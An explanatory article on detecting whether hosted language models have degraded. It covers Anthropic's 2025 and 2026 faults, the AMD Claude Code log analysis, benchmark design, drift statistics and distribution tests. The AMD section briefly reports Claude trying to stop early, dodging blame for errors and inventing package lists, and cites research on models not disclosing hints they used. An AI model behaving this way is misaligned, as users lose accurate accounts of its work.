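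The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the size of the batch. One customer's answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The effect on each probability is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is more likely, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

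Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. But the system was slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. Few providers are likely to accept that slowdown, so two different answers to the same prompt don't show that the model has changed. This variation also shouldn't make answers worse on average.

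Lower numerical precision can make a model worse. A provider saves memory and time by using fewer digits throughout. For example, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the weights need, but it makes the rounding errors larger on every request. Users sometimes suspect providers of lowering precision when servers are busy. Anthropic has written that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't confirm that directly, but precision did cause problems by accident in one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs.

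### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Two other faults overlapped with the routing error that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. One began on August 25, 2025, when a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused models to assign high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who wrote in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or a program with an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It was easy to recognise as a fault because a company secretly weakening a model would be unlikely to introduce such visible errors.

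The precision problem was much harder to find. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. The 16-bit and 32-bit steps sometimes produced different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token could then disappear from the selection. Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

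According to Anthropic, the shortcut could pick entirely the wrong tokens, but only with some model setups and at particular batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Because batch size depends on traffic, such a bug could plausibly make a model worse at busy hours and better at night. To a user who recorded that pattern, it would look like good evidence of deliberate rationing.

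Anthropic gave the share of requests affected only for the routing fault. It confirmed the compiler bug on one model, Haiku 3.5, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The two chip faults didn't affect customers who used Claude through other cloud companies, and few of their requests were misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Someone who had run the same prompts through Anthropic and Amazon would have had a fair chance of seeing that the model's weights were not the cause.

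Anthropic's own evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they may barely affect a test that scores only the final result. The company also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the reports they received described different symptoms on different platforms. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the misrouting much worse. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect them to the change.

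On September 12, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. The announcement came 38 days after the routing fault began, even though the company could inspect every part of the system.

### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic traced the complaints of March and April 2026 to different causes, namely the lower default effort, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and the instruction to write shorter answers. The weights and the API were unaffected. Anthropic gave exact dates for each cause but didn't say how many people each one affected. The problems started at different times and affected different users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

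Lower effort probably hurt some users far more than others. In a small experiment by the software vendor Latitude, an AI agent that could run tests on its own code solved 18 out of 18 problems at all five effort levels. When it couldn't run tests, it solved 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 out of 13, from the lowest effort level to the highest. Even if Anthropic's internal finding that medium effort was only slightly less capable is right on average, it could be badly wrong for a project without tests.

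Anthropic introduced the reasoning bug while trying to make idle sessions faster and cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each change remain available to the model. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the software cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning available, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

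The deletions also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits faster than expected. One bug had therefore led to complaints about both worse answers and usage limits, and a suspicious customer could easily have taken these problems as a plan to save computing power.

Internal checks again missed the bug, including human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find it. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

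Anthropic was slow to explain itself in public. When Fortune (2026) asked about the complaints in mid-April, Anthropic declined to answer specific questions on the record. It published its account about a week later.

### What one team's session logs showed

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Her collaborator Ben Vanik also posted the analysis behind the complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the analysis from 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

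The number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call. The first two measures are better evidence than an impression of laziness because they are based on counts of what the model did.

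The data still don't isolate the cause. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and 15,000 in the bad one, so the baseline is fairly small, and Claude had accidentally deleted many of the January logs. The weekly ratio of reads to edits had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 by the first week of February, before any change Anthropic has acknowledged. The ratio evidently depends a lot on the work, which also changed, from one to three concurrent sessions in February to between five and ten or more in March, across more projects.

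Another count in the analysis is weaker than it looks because of how the team chose what to count. Vanik's script searched for phrases that Claude used when it tried to stop early or avoid blame for an error, and it found 173 cases after March 8 and none before. The team had added each phrase after a specific incident, so the list was bound to fit the later sessions better than the earlier ones.

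Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny and agreed that two changes could have affected how long Claude reasoned. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 9 with *adaptive thinking*, in which the model sets how much it reasons, and lowered the default effort in early March. Cherny disputed the analysis's central claim, that the decline resulted from Anthropic hiding the reasoning, a change it rolled out gradually between March 5 and March 12. He wrote that this change affected only the display and made the product faster.

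The dates support Cherny on this point. By the analysis's own estimate, reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February, before Anthropic hid any of it. Adaptive thinking fits that timing better. The lower effort setting began only a day or two before the hiding did, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated in the logs.

The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, because reasoning length varied more from hour to hour after March 8. This is unconvincing, because evenings and nights together had less reasoning than working hours. Reasoning peaked at 1 a.m., but that figure rests on 13 samples.

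Anthropic's explanation may also be incomplete, though the three causes it published in April are probably real. After reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny reported that the sessions had run at high effort throughout. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, which is not among the three published causes. Laurenzo had also found that no effort setting fixed the problem, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

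VibeCodeHQ also reports that when Cherny was asked about internal changes that might explain the decline, he said he knew of none. The bug that deleted reasoning had started on March 26, but presumably Cherny hadn't heard of it yet. A provider's false denial is therefore evidence of a pretext only if the person who made it knew it was false.

Hiding the reasoning removed evidence that users had relied on. In the replies to bcherny, one user described stopping Claude when its reasoning went in the wrong direction. Another had software that interrupted Claude whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared in its reasoning, because the word usually preceded a poor shortcut. Once Anthropic hid the reasoning, the transcripts on users' computers no longer contained it. Vanik had to estimate its length from the length of an encrypted signature attached to each block. The two lengths had a correlation of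 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks where both were available, but length doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

Users could restore summaries with a setting. Even the full text would have been an imperfect guide to how the model reached its answers. One commenter cited Anthropic research in which an older Claude model mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time. Several commenters assumed that the real purpose of hiding the text was to prevent distillation. In his reply, Cherny mentioned only speed and the fact that most people don't read the text. Both purposes could have played a part, but the exchange doesn't show whether they did.

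### The Gemini name that moved

In May 2025 Google pointed the name "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" at a newer model, dated May 6. Developers were angry because they had taken the date in the name as a promise that the model would stay fixed. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer reported that requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes. Another's application stopped working because the new model's longer reasoning apparently used up the whole output limit. That developer posted a response from Google's API with a field naming the newer model, so anyone who had recorded that field could have seen the switch.

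Google disclosed the change at launch, so the thread isn't quite right to call it silent. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion posted by arnaudsm quoted the launch article saying that the previous version "now points to the most recent version". A post quoted in *Discussion of gemini-2.5-pro-05-06* likewise told developers that their calls would move automatically. But developers complained that they had no advance warning and no way to decline.

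Google's defenders pointed out that its terms allowed preview models to change without notice. The critics agreed but said a date in a model's name is meaningless if the model behind it can change. Their best example was the Aider coding benchmark. Its maintainers found an error in their published cost for the March model and could no longer rerun the test to correct it. One user wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* that the old model remained available through Vertex, Google's cloud service. Google later redirected the May 6 name as well, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

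A dated model name therefore guarantees only what the provider has promised in writing. Anthropic's explicit commitment not to change the weights behind a snapshot is a stronger assurance than any naming format. A preview label is a reason to expect less stability.

### Why complaints alone are weak evidence

Users were right in both of Anthropic's cases. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems", and users noticed the 2025 faults before the company's tests detected them. But people would also complain about a model that never changed.

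Even if a model hasn't changed, some users will have a bad day with it by chance. Suppose that a model solves 80% of the tasks people give it, and that each user tries five a day. Each day, about 6% of users will see it fail at least three times. With 100,000 users, that is roughly 5,800 people who may sincerely think the model got worse overnight. If a few hundred of them post about it and the other 94,200 users post nothing, readers of a forum could easily conclude that the model has got much worse. These figures are invented, but any large service has the same problem.

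People are also surprised by a new model's successes at first, but after a month they take them for granted and notice mainly the failures. Success also encourages users to attempt harder work. Vanik's team took on larger projects in March because February had gone so well, and larger projects give a model more opportunities to make mistakes.

Collections of complaints make the selection bias worse. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (August 2026) gathered a week of Reddit posts about AI products that seemed to be doing less. The complaints included shorter answers from Perplexity, stricter usage limits on Codex, and Google's apparent neglect of a Gemini model that some users preferred. The site exists to document AI's failings, so it had no reason to look for satisfied customers. The complaints also had little in common. A lower usage limit, for example, is a real loss, but it doesn't mean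 the answers got worse.

An official notice of "degraded performance" can refer to request errors rather than worse answers. On November 27, 2026, Anthropic's status page carried the notice *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The incident involved elevated errors on requests, and the notice doesn't mention weaker answers. Someone who matched complaints about quality to the dates of such notices could wrongly conclude that they were connected.

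A complaint is much more useful if someone else can reproduce the problem. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback directly or posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults of 2026. If a post gives the exact prompt, date, model name and effort setting, a stranger can run the same request many times and count how often it fails.

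## Tracking a fixed benchmark and keeping a version log

To learn whether a served model has become worse at a whole kind of work, an auditor needs to repeatedly run a *fixed benchmark*, a set of tasks and scoring rules that don't change. Retrying a failed prompt shows only whether that prompt still fails. The auditor also needs a log of anything else that could have changed between runs. A small company can manage both, but a careless benchmark can show a large decline when the model behaves differently but is no less capable.

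### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of the subject, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these versions as separately named snapshots, so the comparison couldn't reveal an unannounced change to a model that kept the same name. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

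Many users already suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and they took the study as confirmation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The first version of the study had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version was doing the arithmetic, but because the original test contained only primes, the change in default answer looked like a collapse in ability.

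Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's *capability* (what it can do) from its *behaviour* (how it responds to a particular prompt). Later training can change behaviour a lot while capability stays much the same. They found no evidence in the study that GPT-4 had lost any capability.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revised version, and the accuracy figures above come from it. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time. But the March version got about 70% of the composites right, so it wasn't always guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor's result probably differs because they left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, so many were even. The March version apparently identified the easy ones by working through the steps the prompt asked for. The June version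 usually skipped those steps, and its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Anyone who relied on that prompt did get worse answers, regardless of what the model could still do.

The programming results were just as easy to misread. GPT-4 was given 50 problems, and the share of its answers that ran and passed their tests unedited fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, 70% of that version's answers passed. Software that ran the code automatically would have broken, while someone who copied the code by hand might have noticed a slight improvement. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra made a similar point about applications built on a behaviour that then changes.

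An auditor can avoid these problems by balancing the correct answers and keeping two scores. The strict score counts an answer as wrong if it breaks the required format, and the lenient score ignores formatting. If only the strict score falls, the model's behaviour has changed, and the customer may be able to fix the problem by changing the prompt.

### Choosing tasks and freezing everything else

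For the company that uses Claude to suggest refunds, the best tasks are past cases where its staff agree on the right decision. About half should deserve a refund, so a model that always gives the same answer can't score well. The company should include awkward cases, because a decline is likely to show there first. It should also remove customers' personal details.

The most informative tasks are ones the model passes sometimes, because a task it always fails can't reveal a decline. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) describes a daily benchmark of about 100 everyday tasks. Models averaged below 15% at counting clothes in a closet and reading bookshelves, so those tasks can hardly show a model getting worse. A few very easy tasks are still worth including, because a sudden failure on them is an easy way to detect a serious fault.

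The tasks should also stay unpublished. According to AI Stupid Level, a website that tests models around the clock, providers optimised against its tasks when they were public. The provider still receives unpublished tasks with every run and could in principle recognise them. It could also mistake the test runs for distillation, so the auditor should keep the test code and schedule ready to show the provider, and avoid prompts that ask for the model's full reasoning.

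Everything except the served model then has to stay the same. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of open models, fixes the exact revision of the model, its numerical precision, the maximum answer length, the 200 questions, three wordings of the prompt, and the rule for extracting an answer from the text. API customers can't fix the first two, but they can fix the rest. Averaging over three wordings prevents one unlucky phrase from looking like a general decline. The extraction rule can also shift the score. If a model gets 120 of 200 questions right and gives 20 answers that the software can't read, it scores 60% if those 20 count as wrong and 67% if they are excluded.

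A program should do the scoring where possible. Software can check whether a refund decision is correct or whether repaired code passes its tests, and it will apply the same rule next year. Some outputs, such as letters to customers, require judgement, and many auditors use another language model as the judge. That model may change too. As a precaution, auditors can run an open model as the judge on their own computers, or keep 100 old answers and have the judge score them again each time they run the benchmark. If those scores change, the judge has changed.

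*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a coding benchmark that uses a panel of judge models to reduce variation. A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's biases but won't help much if several judges are updated at once. The benchmark also gives each model three attempts at a task and measures how often at least one succeeds and how often all three do. The second figure is far more sensitive to unreliability. If the chance of success on each attempt falls from 80% to 70%, the chance of at least one success falls from 99% to 97%, but the chance of three successes falls from 51% to 34%.

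Before looking for a decline, the auditor should run the whole set over several days, including a weekend, to learn how much the results vary when nothing is known to have changed. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they put the same survey questions twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. The March version's answers differed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than randomness could explain.

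After that, the runs should follow a schedule. One of the August 2025 faults affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to the notice Willison quoted. A weekly test would have had about a one-in-three chance of running during the fault, while a daily test would have run at least twice. GardenBench starts at 2 a.m. Eastern time, which makes its daily results comparable, but it could miss a fault that appears only when servers are busy. A second run in the afternoon would cover those hours.

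### How many tasks it takes

Suppose that a model passes 60% of the tasks and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 55%. A common standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and catches a real fall of that size 80% of the time. If the auditor uses different tasks in each period, the number needed per period is:

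tasks = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power, and the part in brackets reflects how much results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

An auditor who uses the same tasks each time needs far fewer of them, because they can compare each task with itself and ignore those whose result stayed the same (McNemar's test). Suppose 10% of tasks turn from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The fall is still 5 points, but about 470 tasks are enough to detect it. About 47 of them get worse and 23 get better, whereas with an unchanged model those 70 would split roughly evenly.

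The table gives the approximate number of tasks per period for falls of other sizes. The last column assumes that 5% of tasks always turn from wrong to right by chance.

| Fall from 60% to | Different tasks each time | Same tasks each time |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 9,500 | 2,350 |
| 55% | 1,530 | 470 |
| 50% | 385 | 155 |
| 40% | 95 | 55 |

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. Ten questions about one refund case provide much less evidence than ten questions about separate cases, since a model that misunderstands the one case will probably get most of its questions wrong.

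An auditor with few tasks can run each of them several times. Suppose a model always passes 50 of 100 tasks, always fails 30, and passes the other 20 half the time. Its average is 60%, and its score typically moves by about 2.2 points from run to run. If the auditor used 100 new tasks for each run, the score would move by about 4.9 points. With the fixed tasks, three runs in each period are almost enough to detect a 5-point fall. The result applies only to those 100 tasks, so the auditor could miss a decline in work they don't cover. An average can also hide a severe fall that affects only a few kinds of request.

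The cost depends mostly on how long the tasks are. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* lists a cost of $0.85 for one run of its coding tests on that model. Each run has seven tasks with seven attempts each, so an attempt costs less than two cents, and 470 similar tasks would cost about $8. Its reasoning test costs $6.88 for only four long sessions, so 470 sessions would cost about $800. A company that depends on long sessions may therefore have to settle for detecting larger falls.

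Checking for a change of any kind is much cheaper when a service reports log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detected very small changes from a single output token per request, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A benchmark is still necessary to find out whether the answers got worse.

### Testing every day without constant false alarms

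An auditor who tests at the 5% level every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changes. Anyone who publishes only the alarms will seem to have repeatedly caught the provider degrading the model. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper, warns that even low error rates produce frequent alerts when a system makes many checks, and that people then start to ignore the alerts.

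The simplest remedy is to rerun the benchmark after an alarm and act only if the new results are also low. Two independent tests at the 5% level will both give a false alarm less than once a year on average. The second test has to use only the new results, because including the low score that caused the alarm would bias it towards confirming a fall.

Factories use *control charts* to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. In the basic version, the auditor plots each day's score and draws limits three standard deviations (a measure of typical daily variation) above and below the baseline average. An unchanged model's score crosses a limit about once a year. In the example with 100 tasks, the lower limit is about 53%, so the auditor would notice a drop to 45% almost immediately. But if the model fell to 55%, its score would be below the limit on only about one day in five.

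Small, lasting falls are easier to catch by adding up evidence over time. A *sequential test* does this without increasing the risk of a false alarm each time the auditor looks. The auditor starts with the number 1 and draws tasks at random from the set, multiplying the number by 0.55 ÷ 0.60 after each pass and by 0.45 ÷ 0.40 after each failure. Each multiplier is the probability of that result if the model has fallen to 55%, divided by its probability if the model is still at 60%. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. If the model has fallen to 55%, the number reaches 20 after about 580 tasks on average. The test requires an accurate baseline. If the true starting rate was 56%, the number will eventually reach 20 even if the model hasn't changed.

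While the model performs normally, the number shrinks towards zero, so if performance falls after several good months, the number has a long way to climb before it reveals the fall. A *cumulative sum* chart solves this by never letting the number drop below 1. With this change, the chart will eventually give a false alarm, so the auditor picks a threshold above 20 to make false alarms as rare as needed. A higher threshold also makes the chart slower to catch a real fall.

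### Public trackers in 2026

MarginLab's tracker runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to exceed 13.8 points to count as significant in one day's results, 4.8 points over 350 tasks and 2.3 over 1,400. A single day's results can therefore reveal only large changes. The tracker also records tokens, cost, running time and tool calls, which can give an early sign of degradation. For example, a model that makes more tool calls to solve the same tasks may have become worse even if its score hasn't dropped.

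In early 2026 MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month, as a user pointed out in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage. A co-author of the original SWE-bench replied that 50 tasks once a day were too few, and that overloaded servers could cause some of the variation. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab also always uses the latest Claude Code release and the newest model, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. This is reasonable because it matches what most users experience, but a lower score could come from the client, the model, or both. The drop is decent evidence that something got worse, but we can infer very little about the cause from it.

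GardenBench covers 16 models from seven companies for less than $50 a run, though it tests the most expensive models less than once a day. In a July 2026 trial, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on July 26 and scored lower the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest a connection, but the evidence is weak because scores on about 100 tasks can easily move by several points from one day to the next, and a lower score usually follows a record high. Two more weeks of runs in August showed no consistent trend for any model.

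GardenBench also shows how strict scoring can mislead. It marks an answer wrong if the model adds any text to it, and Claude models often added reasoning despite instructions not to. That may explain why Claude Fable 5 scored 15% at decoding simple ciphers while Claude Opus 5 scored 85%. A small update that stopped Fable from adding reasoning could raise its score sharply without making it better at decoding.

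AI Stupid Level has the most elaborate design of the three. It runs coding tasks every four hours, longer reasoning and tool-use tasks daily, and two short probes every hour to catch a sudden collapse. Its *AI drift detection* describes using a Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the cumulative sum chart, to detect slower declines. Each day the test takes the amount by which the score falls short of its running average, subtracts a tolerance of 0.01, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total is 0.30 above its lowest point.

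If these constants refer to scores between 0 and 1, a lasting 5-point fall after 75 steady days would trigger an alarm on the ninth day. After ten steady days, the alarm would take 16 days, because the new low scores would quickly pull down the average. A lasting 2-point fall after 75 steady days would probably never trigger one. None of the site's 75 detectors, three for each of 25 models, had fired as of November 8, 2026. In early December the site showed no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5. That is good evidence against a large, lasting fall on those tasks, but it doesn't rule out a small one or a decline in other kinds of work.

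The site's clearest finding, on August 12, 2026, was that a new build of DeepSeek V4 Pro had started giving answers twice as long, up from 728 tokens to 1,478, and responding 72% more slowly. A customer billed by the token would have paid more for the same work. In September 2026, the site retracted 492 reports of drift because of a fault in its own measurement. It records the exact version of the tests with every score, and any auditor should do the same, because a change in the tests can look just like a change in the model.

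### What to write in the log

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a detected change may come from the prompts, the document retrieval system, the tools or the refusal policy, as well as from the model. The auditor can narrow down the cause by recording the following for every request.

| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Time, in UTC | A match with an update or an outage |
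| Model name requested and model name returned | An alias that moved, or a fallback |
| Fingerprint or build identifier, if the provider returns one | A new build or server setup under the same name |
| Settings, such as effort and maximum length | A difference between runs, or reliance on a default that may change |
| Region and account | A problem limited to some servers or customers |
| Stop reason | Refusals and cut-off answers |
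| Input and output token counts | Longer hidden instructions, or shorter reasoning |
| Delay | Busy servers, or a different model or chip |
| Client version | An update to the tool that sends the requests |
| Hashes of the prompt and the output | Whether two texts are exactly the same |

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, so an auditor can compare hashes to check that two runs sent the same prompt. The hash should cover the whole request, including the system prompt and tool descriptions that a client adds. Comparing hashes of the answers is less useful, since an unchanged model often words its answers differently from one run to the next. The auditor should keep the full text of the answers, and can use their hashes later to show that nobody has edited them.

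Recording the stop reason keeps auditors from making the common mistake of counting timeouts and refusals as wrong answers. GardenBench counts any answer that takes more than five minutes as a failure, and Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of its tasks. That rule is fair to users who won't wait, but it makes a slow server look like a less capable model. AI Stupid Level records refusals separately and leaves those sessions out of the score. An auditor who reports wrong answers, refusals and timeouts as three separate rates can see which one has changed.

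A benchmark that always requests high effort would have missed Anthropic's March 2026 change to Claude Code's default effort. One that relied on the default would have measured that change mixed in with any others. Running a few tasks at both a fixed effort setting and the default would help separate them.

Once the log shows a change, the auditor can compare its date with the provider's announcements. Anthropic linked fixes for Claude Code to client versions. For example, its April 10 fix for the bug that deleted earlier reasoning came in version 2.1.101, so a user who had logged client versions could have checked whether the forgetfulness ended with that update. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said its public changelog had covered two of the changes, but a changelog can't list a bug the company hasn't found.

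The auditor should write down the date of a score change before opening the changelog, because frequent updates make coincidences likely. If a provider publishes an entry on a third of all days, there is an 87% chance that at least one falls within two days of any given date. Precise times help the auditor rule out incidents as causes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) shows that the company began investigating at 11:30 UTC on January 28 and that the service had fully recovered by 11:50. Those errors could spoil a benchmark run under way at the time, but they couldn't explain low scores that evening.

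### A worked incident

Suppose that a software company has 470 private repair tasks. Every Monday it runs them through a provider's coding tool, and again directly through the API with its own fixed instructions. One Monday the tool's score drops from 60% to 53%. The log and the follow-up tests give these results, all invented:

| Run | Tasks passed, out of 470 |
|---|---|
| First Monday, tool version 4.2 | 282 |
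| First Monday, API with the company's instructions | 287 |
| Second Monday, tool version 4.3 | 249 |
| Second Monday, API with the company's instructions | 285 |
| Tuesday, tool version 4.2 reinstalled | 280 |
| Tuesday, tool version 4.3 again | 251 |
| Tuesday, API with version 4.2's instructions | 281 |
| Tuesday, API with version 4.3's instructions | 254 |

The company first checks that the fall is real. Between the two Mondays, 52 tasks run in the tool went from right to wrong and 19 went from wrong to right. If the system had not changed, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Through the API, the numbers were 24 and 22, which is ordinary variation.

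Next it looks at the log. The model names and the fingerprint are the same in both weeks, but the client version is different. The first request of each task has grown from 8,200 to 8,580 tokens and has a new prompt hash, and the average output has shrunk from 2,900 to 2,050 tokens. This evidence points to the update, but it isn't conclusive, because the provider could have changed something on its servers for the tool's users on the same day.

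So on Tuesday the company reinstalls the old version and runs both in random order. The old version scores as well as before. If the model itself had got worse, both versions would have scored about 250, and the API with the company's own instructions most likely would have too. The lower score therefore comes with the new version, but the provider can see which version sent each request and could treat the two differently. To rule this out, the company copies each version's instructions and sends them through the API from its own software. The new instructions lower the score there too.

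The company then compares the two texts and finds an added paragraph with instructions to give shorter answers. It can stay on version 4.2 for now and send the provider the paragraph, the scores and a few of the tasks that began to fail.

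## Statistical tests for whether the model has changed

A benchmark scores each answer only as right or wrong and ignores other information, such as the wording and the words the model nearly chose. An auditor who keeps this information can test whether today's answers come from the same *distribution* as earlier ones, that is, whether the model still gives each possible answer with the same probability. This takes far less text than a benchmark, which needs hundreds of tasks to detect a 5-point fall. One of the tests below needs only 20 tokens of output. But a positive result shows only that something changed. The new answers could be worse, better, or different in ways that don't matter to customers.

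Every test needs a *reference*, a set of answers from the model the auditor expects. If the weights are public, the auditor can produce these answers by running the model themselves. For closed models such as Claude, the reference has to be earlier answers from the same service, or answers from another company that sells the same model. Earlier answers reveal only changes made after the auditor began collecting them. The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 was there at launch, so comparing the model's answers with its earlier ones could not have exposed it.

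### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares whole answers. They gave each model 25 short passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. They collected about ten continuations per passage from the reference and ten from the model under test. The similarity of two continuations is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) combines three averages of this similarity:

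MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here k is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, x and x′ are two reference answers, y and y′ are two answers from the API, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the MMD is about 0.

Suppose the reference gives "the cat sat" and "the cat slept", while the API gives "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". The two reference answers match at two positions, and so do the two API answers. The four pairs that take one answer from each set match at 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

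To judge whether 2 is large, the auditor regroups the four answers into new pairs and recalculates. The other two possible groupings both give −1. The original grouping has the highest of the three values, which would happen by chance a third of the time, so the *p-value* (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) is 1/3. Four answers are too few to show a change. With ten on each side, there are 92,378 ways to split them, so a real difference can produce a much smaller p-value.

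In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test detected reduced numerical precision and watermarking (hiding a statistical signature in the text) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were not. An auditor may therefore be able to detect a general update without knowing which subject it concerned.

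Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success with the same test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* On smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit precision stayed below 20%. It worked better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by using the 8-bit version for only some of the answers. When that share was a fifth, the test's detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate.

Gao and colleagues also tested commercial services in the summer of 2024. They examined 31 endpoints (an *endpoint* here is one model as served by one company) offering four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's weights at either 16-bit or 32-bit precision. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as those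 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. They were also less varied, so either a changed sampling setting or changed weights might explain the difference. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed measures that would change the answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this interest and reports that Together didn't see the results before publication.

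### Hiding the audit in ordinary traffic

A provider could easily recognise someone who sends the same 25 passages ten times each, and answer those requests with the full model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending questions that real people have asked chatbots, each only once.

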